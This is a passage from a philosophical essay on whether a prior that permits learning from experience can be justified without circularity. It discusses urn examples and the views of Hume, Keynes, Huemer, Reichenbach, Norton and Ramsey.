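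This is a more natural question to ask people than what their exact credences are, but the answers can leave much about their priors undetermined. Suppose that step n of the procedure lists the sequences that begin with n strictly alternating balls, starting with black. The equal-sequences prior gives ten such balls a probability of 1/1,024, and the equal-proportions prior gives them 1/2,772. Both priors are compatible at every step, although they lead to different inferences from the first black ball.

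How fast the runs listed by the procedure grow also matters. Equal proportions is not compatible with a procedure that lists runs of n black balls at step n, since it gives ten in a row a probability of 1/11. It is compatible if step n lists runs of 2ⁿ black balls, because the run at step 10 is then 1,024 balls long and has a probability of 1/1,025. Someone who knows only that a long run of black balls would surprise them may not know which of these procedures describes them.

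For people who want a single prior, Lopez-Wild proposes an average of the compatible ones. Each prior in the average assigns probability 1 to the average agreeing with it in the long run. But the average needs weights, and these matter most at the beginning. If the equal-sequences and equal-proportions priors have equal weights, the probability of a second black ball after the first is 7/12, or 0.58. If the equal-sequences prior has nine times the weight of the other, it is 0.52. Lopez-Wild accepts that subjective and objective Bayesians will disagree about where these weights should come from, just as they disagree about priors.

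## Whether a prior that permits learning can be justified without circularity

A baby whose prior gives every sequence of balls the same probability is coherent, conditionalizes correctly and never learns anything about the next ball. Most people would say it reasons badly. To defend this verdict, we need a reason to prefer priors that permit learning. It isn't enough that people who learn from experience have done better than people who don't, because that is a fact about the past, and under the equal sequences prior, past results give no information about future ones.

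### Hume's argument, restated for priors

David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, notes that Hume discussed only inferences about causes and effects, and described them as operations of the mind. Later philosophers dropped both restrictions, which leaves an argument like this:

1. If anything justifies inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones, it is either deduction or experience.
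2. Deduction cannot justify it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course.
3. Experience cannot justify it without a further inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is the kind of inference in question.

Therefore nothing justifies it.

To restate this for priors, we can use a classification from Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. Suppose that a process has given the same result every time so far. An inductive prior makes that result more probable next time than it was at the start, a sceptical prior leaves its probability unchanged, and a counter-inductive prior lowers it. All three are coherent, since each is right for some possible set-up. A sceptical prior suits a coin known to be fair. A counter-inductive one suits Russian roulette, where the probability that the gun fires rises from 1/6 to 1/5 to 1/4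 as the player survives. The argument then becomes:

1. Experience bears on unobserved cases only by way of a prior.
2. Deduction cannot exclude sceptical and counter-inductive priors, because they are coherent.
3. Experience can favour inductive priors only for someone whose own prior already lets the past bear on the future.

The third step holds even in a case where experience seems to pick out the prior that learns. Suppose someone gives equal proportions and equal sequences a probability of 1/2 each. Ten black balls in a row have a probability of 1/11 on equal proportions and 1/1,024 on equal sequences, so after seeing them this person thinks equal proportions about 93 times as probable as equal sequences. But the person's overall prior was inductive from the start, since it gave a second black ball a probability of 7/12 after the first. The same ten balls would have no effect on someone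 who was certain of equal sequences.

The record also does not distinguish equal proportions from a rival prior that makes the same predictions for the first ten balls and then reverses them. Both priors give the ten black balls a probability of 1/11, but equal proportions gives the next ball an 11/12 probability of being black, while the rival gives it 1/12. Anyone who prefers equal proportions to this rival after ten draws must have preferred it before the first draw.

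### Circles in premises and circles in rules

An argument can be circular because one of its premises assumes the conclusion. Mill held that inductions depend on a law of causation, and supported that law by induction from many cases. If every induction needs the law as a premise, so does the induction meant to establish it. Keynes complained that Mill hardly tried to hide this circularity.

A different kind of circularity arises when a method is used to support itself. Norton's example is the argument that induction has worked so far, so it will continue to work. The premise is only about the past and does not assume the conclusion, but inferring the conclusion from it requires induction. Laplace's definition of probability in terms of "equally possible" cases risked a third kind of circularity, that of a circular definition. Karl Popper described the problem of justifying induction as a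 regress, in which each rule of inference needs another rule to justify it. This differs from the regress that Lewis and Reichenbach argued about, in which each probability rested on another.

An argument that assumes its conclusion as a premise is useless, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too. Using induction as the rule of inference in an argument for induction is less serious. If induction had usually failed, the same reasoning would have counted against it, so the argument is some kind of test of induction. But it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already use induction.

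With priors, it is hard to distinguish assuming a premise from following a rule. Yudkowsky showed that a prior over sequences contains the same information as a rule for predicting the next ball. One person may state as a premise that all proportions of black balls are equally likely. Another may just follow the matching rule, which gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is black after one black ball. They will make the same predictions and take the same things for granted. Only the first can be accused of assuming a premise, but the second has no better reason to expect a black ball.

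### Keynes on raising the probability of induction

Keynes thought that experience can support the assumption behind induction without a circle, provided that the assumption has some probability to begin with. The argument in *A Treatise on Probability* starts from a calculation. Let g be a generalisation, such as "every ball in this urn is black", and let p₀ be its probability before any draws. Let qₙ be the probability of n black balls in a row if g is false. The probability of g after n black balls is then:

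pₙ = p₀ / (p₀ + qₙ × (1 − p₀))

Each black ball raises this probability, unless the earlier draws had already made that ball certain. But if p₀ is zero, pₙ stays at zero. Keynes showed that pₙ approaches 1 if p₀ is above zero and the probability of each further black ball, given that g is false, stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount. For example, suppose that p₀ is 1/1,000 and that each black ball has a probability of 0.9 if g is false. Then pₙ rises above 1/2 after 66 black balls and reaches 0.97 after 100.

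Keynes's second condition is stricter than it has to be, but we need something like it. Suppose, if g is false, the successive black balls have probabilities of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Then qₙ never falls below 1/2, and a generalisation whose probability starts at 1/3 never reaches 1/2.

Repetition can therefore raise a generalisation's probability but cannot supply its initial probability. The economist W. S. Jevons assumed that any unexamined hypothesis is as likely as not. Keynes thought this indefensible and suggested instead that the many observable properties of things arise from a limited number of underlying ones. For example, a ball's material might determine its weight, smell and colour. If there are finitely many groups of linked properties, there is a positive probability that two properties found together belong to the same group, and so will always occur together. This step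 relies on the principle of indifference, so it requires a way of listing the groups.

Keynes used the term "inductive hypothesis" for the claim that variety is limited in this way. He argued that we don't have to be certain of it. If it has some positive probability on a weaker assumption, we can use experience to raise that probability, as we would for any other hypothesis.

We can test this with two people, Clara and Hugo, who conditionalize on the same ten black balls. A simple version of the inductive hypothesis is that all the balls match, with black and white equally likely. Both give it a starting probability of 0.01. Hugo also gives 0.02 to a rival hypothesis, that the first ten balls match and all later ones are the other colour:

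| | Clara, before | Clara, after | Hugo, before | Hugo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the balls match | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| The first ten match, the rest are the other colour | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| The colours are independent | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| The eleventh ball is black | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Clara's case supports Keynes. She nearly ruled out the inductive hypothesis at first, did not use it as a premise, and now thinks it probable because of what she has seen. But Hugo gave it the same starting probability, and experience has raised it about thirtyfold for him too, yet he expects the next ball to be white. Keynes noted in a footnote that evidence for the inductive hypothesis need not strengthen the arguments that the hypothesis itself would strengthen, but he simply assumed that in this case it does.

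A black eleventh ball would refute Hugo's rival hypothesis, but he could have favoured others on which the colour changes later. He cannot favour all of them equally, because his probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so if the balls stay black he will eventually agree with Clara. Nothing determines how long that will take. To learn as Clara does, a person must give the inductive hypothesis a positive probability and give rivals like Hugo's a lower one. Experience cannot supply this preference, because the first ten balls were equally probable on both hypotheses.

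Keynes asked what right we have to the starting probability, and said that calling the assumption "a very little one" does not justify it. He suggested that people who understand the nature of certain objects can know directly that the objects' variety is limited. He thought that people know in a similar way that mere position in time and space makes no difference to what happens. If so, the argument is not circular, because this knowledge is not inferred. But Keynes said that such beliefs do not clearly arise from any single experience, so they are of doubtful use to a baby with only one datum. He did not claim to have given an adequate reason for the theory, and thought it would be absurd to be especially sceptical about induction when the grounds of so many other firm beliefs are just as unclear.

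### Huemer's appeal to explanation

Huemer tries to justify a particular inductive prior without using experience. By his rule of starting from whatever explains the rest, every value from 0 to 1 of c, the chance of drawing black, should be equally probable. The probability of i black balls in a row is then:

∫ cⁱ dc = 1/(i + 1)

After i black balls, the probability of another is therefore 1/(i + 2) divided by 1/(i + 1), which is (i + 1)/(i + 2). After 98 black balls, this is 0.99. On this view, a sceptic who starts by treating all sequences as equally probable is mistaken, because probability should be spread evenly over what explains the results instead of over the results themselves.

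Huemer's argument depends on the assumption that laws of nature are timeless facts that govern events. On the Humean view, laws and chances only summarise events, so the events explain the chances. Huemer's rule then requires equal probabilities for the sequences, which is the sceptic's prior. Huemer counts this against the Humean view because it gives the wrong probabilities. That is a fair objection for someone who already accepts induction, but a sceptic will say that it assumes what Huemer set out to show. To avoid circularity, he needs an independent reason to believe in governing laws.

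The reason wouldn't have to be conclusive. Suppose someone gives a probability of only 0.1 to governing laws, and so to Huemer's prior, and 0.9 to equal sequences. After ten black balls, they will give Huemer's prior a probability of 0.91. This calculation is the same kind as Clara's and has the same limitation, because a convinced Humean may give governing laws a probability of zero.

Governing laws are not quite enough either. The calculation uses a single chance for all the draws. If each draw had its own chance, and we spread probability evenly and independently over the possible values of each, the probability of a second black ball after the first would be 1/2. Huemer can answer that the draws are repetitions of one process under timeless laws, so the chance stays the same. That is plausible, but it brings the uniformity of nature into the argument through the description of laws and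 processes.

Huemer also sees a problem with his own prior, which gives zero probability to the chance being exactly 1 and so seems to rule out ever confirming a deterministic law. He considers giving 1/4 to a law that every result must be black, 1/4 to a law that none can be, and spreading the other 1/2 evenly over the chances in between. Then 97 black balls in a row make the first law 98% probable. But a single black ball gives the next one a 5/6 probability of being black, which Huemer calls "scarcely believable". He suggests adding further possibilities, such as that no law governs the process, which would lower this probability. What the baby should conclude from its first ball therefore depends on which kinds of law the prior should include.

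Some philosophers would avoid these choices by refusing to assign any probability before there is evidence. Huemer replies that they could then never assign one. By the ratio formula, P(H|E) has a value only if P(E) and P(H and E) do, so if no claim about the world has a probability at the start, none has a probability given any evidence. Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek does, would allow P(H|E) to have a value but wouldn't determine what it is. Waiting for more data doesn't help either. Someone might decline to assign probabilities for the first 1,000 draws and then adopt (i + 1)/(i + 2), but choosing that rule over its coherent rivals is as arbitrary at the thousandth draw as at the first. This is a good argument that inquirers need some probabilities that don't come from experience, though it doesn't show that they should use Huemer's.

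### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach gave up trying to show that inductive conclusions are probable, and argued that people should use induction anyway. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, sets out a simple version of the argument:

1. Either nature is uniform or it is not.
2. If nature is uniform, induction will succeed.
3. If nature is not uniform, no method will succeed.

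Therefore, if any method will succeed, induction will.

For Reichenbach, a probability is the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless series. His rule of induction is to use the frequency observed so far as an estimate of that limit, and to keep correcting the estimate as observations come in. If the proportion of black balls has a limit, then by definition it will eventually come within 0.01 of that limit and stay there, and the same is true of any smaller margin. So a person who keeps following the rule will succeed in estimating the limit if it exists, and no other method could do better if the proportion never settles down, because there would be no limit to find.

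This argument is not circular, because it does not assume that nature is uniform or even that it probably is. Reichenbach calls the estimate a "posit", which a person can adopt without believing it. But as Laurence BonJour objected, the argument gives no reason to think any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. Wesley Salmon pointed out that uniformity comes in degrees, so the choice in the first premise is too simple. Shaffer restates the argument to allow for degrees and thinks its conclusion still holds.

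Many other rules are also bound to succeed in the same sense, which is a further problem. All of Carnap's rules with a finite λ eventually approach the observed frequency, including the one with a λ of 1,000. So does a rule that estimates the proportion of black as the observed proportion of *white* for the first million draws and then switches to Reichenbach's method. The vindication applies equally to all these rules, so the baby can't use it to decide what to infer from its first ball. Under Reichenbach's own rule, the baby would posit after one black ball that nearly all the balls are black.

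Shaffer attributes the weakness of Reichenbach's conclusion to Reichenbach's refusal to assume anything beyond particular events. Russell thought that induction needs principles known a priori, which allowed him to say that inductive conclusions are rational to believe. Reichenbach held a similar view when he was younger, but once he rejected such principles, he could offer only a practical reason for using induction. Huemer, by contrast, gets a probability for the next ball, but only by assuming laws that govern it.

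### Norton's case against universal rules

Norton thinks that all such attempts fail because they look for a rule that applies everywhere. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that a logic of induction must favour some logically possible courses of events over others, or it would support no predictions. It is therefore reliable only where the facts are favourable, and no single fact makes it reliable everywhere. Nineteenth-century philosophers looked for such a fact, which they called the uniformity of nature, but their versions were either false or too vague to be useful.

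Norton gives the "doomsday argument" as one example of what goes wrong without suitable facts. Suppose we know only that the world has lasted t years. If it lasts T years in total, the argument assigns a probability of 1/T to our being at year t. So if we had no prior preference among values of T, we should think the world ten times as likely to end now as at ten times its present age. Norton finds it incredible that so little evidence could support such a strong conclusion, and blames the use of probabilities that no facts about the world justify.

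He makes a similar objection to all proofs that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities. A valid deductive proof needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion. If the conclusion is not a truth of logic, the premises must already contain it in some form, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has reason to doubt them. Defenders of the proof then look for a proof of its premises, which is open to the same objection.

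Norton's main illustration in *The Material Theory of Induction* is the argument from accuracy. Suppose that a ball is red, blue or yellow, and that someone has a credence of 0.4 in each colour, a total of 1.2. If we measure inaccuracy by squared errors, theirs is 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.68, whatever the colour. A credence of 1/3 in each would lower it to 0.667. For any credences that break the rules of probability, others that obey them are less inaccurate in every case. This looks like a proof that credences should be probabilities.

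But it depends on squaring the errors. If we cube them instead, the penalty is 0.344 for credences of 0.4 and 0.370 for credences of 1/3, so the incoherent person does better whatever the colour. The table shows the equal credences that have the lowest penalty for different exponents:

| Exponent | Best credence in each colour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 1.99 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
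| 2 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 |

Even changing the exponent in the squared measure from 2 to 2.01 spoils the proof. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this measure in 1950 to stop weather forecasters from adjusting their forecasts to improve their ratings. He assumed that forecasts were probabilities and chose a score that was best when they matched the actual frequencies. Defenders of the accuracy argument now allow a wider class of measures, called strictly proper, on which people with coherent credences always expect their own credences to be the most accurate. Norton replies that this requirement again favours probabilities from the outset.

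He finds the same fault in the betting argument. It assumes that for every claim there is a price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a £1 bet. Suppose someone bets on 100 claims they hold with equal credence, and 60 are true. Buying and selling give the same result only at a price of 60p, so a fair price has to match a frequency, and frequencies already obey the rules of probability. A cautious person might buy only below 40p and sell only above 80p, and the betting argument would not show that they must lose money.

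Norton is right that these proofs could not convince someone who rejects their premises, but calling them circular seems too strong. Every valid argument has premises at least as strong as its conclusion, and the argument is still useful when the premises are easier to accept. Norton answers that he objects in this way only to deductive proofs of claims that are not truths of logic, but many good proofs are of that kind. A subjectivist could also say that coherence alone does not favour any course of events, since some coherent prior fits each one. On that view, only the choice of prior needs favourable facts.

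Norton's remaining argument about that choice rests on a proof, reported in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that no calculus of induction lets people start from a completely neutral state and still learn anything substantial from new evidence. We have already seen this with the full set of priors, and Norton's result extends it beyond probabilities. If it is right, people can use a calculus to revise their opinions, but something outside the calculus has to supply the opinions they start with.

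### Local facts in place of rules

Norton answers that particular facts license inductive inferences. Chemists can generalise from a single sample, as in Jaynes's example, because samples of the same compound tend to behave alike. Mill wondered why a single case is sometimes enough when thousands are sometimes too few. Norton's theory explains this by differences in the background facts, without a general rule. He thinks this dissolves Hume's problem of how to justify a universal rule of induction, because there is no such rule.

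An obvious objection is that the facts that license inductions need justifying too. For example, chemists learned by induction that samples of a compound behave alike, and that induction needed other facts to license it. Norton accepts this but denies that it is a problem. In a mature science, each result is supported by many others, which are themselves supported by others. These lines of support cross and sometimes form loops, so tracing them back does not lead to ever more general facts. Norton argues that loops do harm only if they produce a contradiction or leave the results undetermined, and that scientists deal with both by ordinary means. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, Norton (2013) says that attempts to revive Hume's problem assume a "hierarchical empiricism", in which support runs only upwards from simple observations.

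This is a convincing description of chemistry, but the baby has no mature science. Norton discusses its situation under the name "regress start", the objection that the first inference needs a general fact that nobody could yet have. He replies that inquirers can adopt the fact as a provisional hypothesis and look for support later. So the baby might assume that all the balls in the urn are the same color, conclude that the next one will be black, and test its assumption by drawing more balls and examining other urns.

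On Norton's account, the black ball may support very little when the baby sees it but become good evidence later, when the baby knows more about urns. Scientists often reinterpret old observations in this way. The circularity objection requires the baby to already have, when it sees the ball, whatever it needs to learn from it. Premise (3) of the objection, which requires a probability before the data, seems to overlook that the baby can reinterpret the ball later.

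But the baby could equally have adopted Hugo's hypothesis that the colour changes after ten balls, which also fits ten black balls. Norton would say that the results are undetermined here and tell the baby to look further. The eleventh ball would decide between these two hypotheses, but there will always be others on which the colour changes later. To dismiss those, the baby would need to know that urns do not behave like that, and it could have learned this only from observations that are open to the same doubt. A science built on hypotheses like Hugo's might have as many lines of support as ours. Norton could answer that nobody has produced one, and that every inference in our science has its own justification, so there is nothing left to justify. That answer will not satisfy someone who wants a reason to prefer our science as a whole to an imagined rival.

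It also matters whether a fact must be known, or only true, to justify an inference. If it only has to be true, the baby's inference is good whenever the balls do match, and no earlier inference is necessary, but the baby can't tell whether its inference is good. If the fact must be known, the baby needs knowledge before its first inference, and the original objection still applies. Norton regards inductive support as independent of what anyone believes, which suggests that truth is enough. That would remove the circularity from inductive support itself, but not from Keynes's question of how a person could be rational in relying on it.

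### Standards that examine themselves

Ramsey thought that philosophers should stop looking for a justification from outside induction. In *Truth and Probability*, he proposed judging habits of thought by how often they lead to the truth. If someone always concludes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, their best degree of confidence in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Ramsey considered induction a very useful habit because, in our world, its conclusions are mostly true. We have to use induction to find out how useful it is, but he wrote that "in this circle lies nothing vicious". He compared it with memory, which we can test only by remembering the results of the tests. We cannot prove to someone who doubts their memory that the world did not begin two minutes ago, but this troubles few people.

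There is a good case that the circle is harmless. Nobody can examine their standards without using some standards, so it is unreasonable to single out induction for this. A method can also fail the examination. A person who tests their memory may find that it is poor, and Ramsey said we would stop preferring the simplest laws that fit the facts if they regularly failed to fit new ones. Keynes similarly argued that we cannot have even probable knowledge unless the fact that something seems true to us on inspection is some reason to think it is true.

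However, other standards can also pass their own tests. A counter-inductive reasoner, for example, expects runs to end. After w white balls in n draws, they give the next ball a probability of (w + 1)/(n + 2) of being black, so after ten black balls they give another a probability of 1/12. This prior is coherent. If we point out that their predictions have nearly always been wrong, they can reason counter-inductively about that record and conclude that the method is now likely to succeed. Ramsey's defence of using induction to examine induction seems to permit this too.

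A defender of induction can reply that evidence can change the mind of even the most extreme counter-inductive reasoner, provided they allow some small chance of being wrong and conditionalize. Their prior gave ten black balls in a row a probability of about one in 40 million, compared with 1/11 on equal proportions. If they had initially given equal proportions a probability of one in a million, it would now be 78% probable, and they would expect another black ball. But this calculation works only if the alternative they allow for is one that learns. They might instead have allowed for hypotheses like Hugo's, which fit the ten balls just as well but predict that the next will be white.

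Passing its own test doesn't show that a standard is good, although failing would show that something is wrong. Ramsey could still say that induction is better than counter-induction because it leads to more true beliefs. This may well be true, and people who use induction have plenty of evidence for it. But a counter-inductive reasoner would draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and Ramsey admitted that we cannot prove to someone without the habit of induction that they are wrong.
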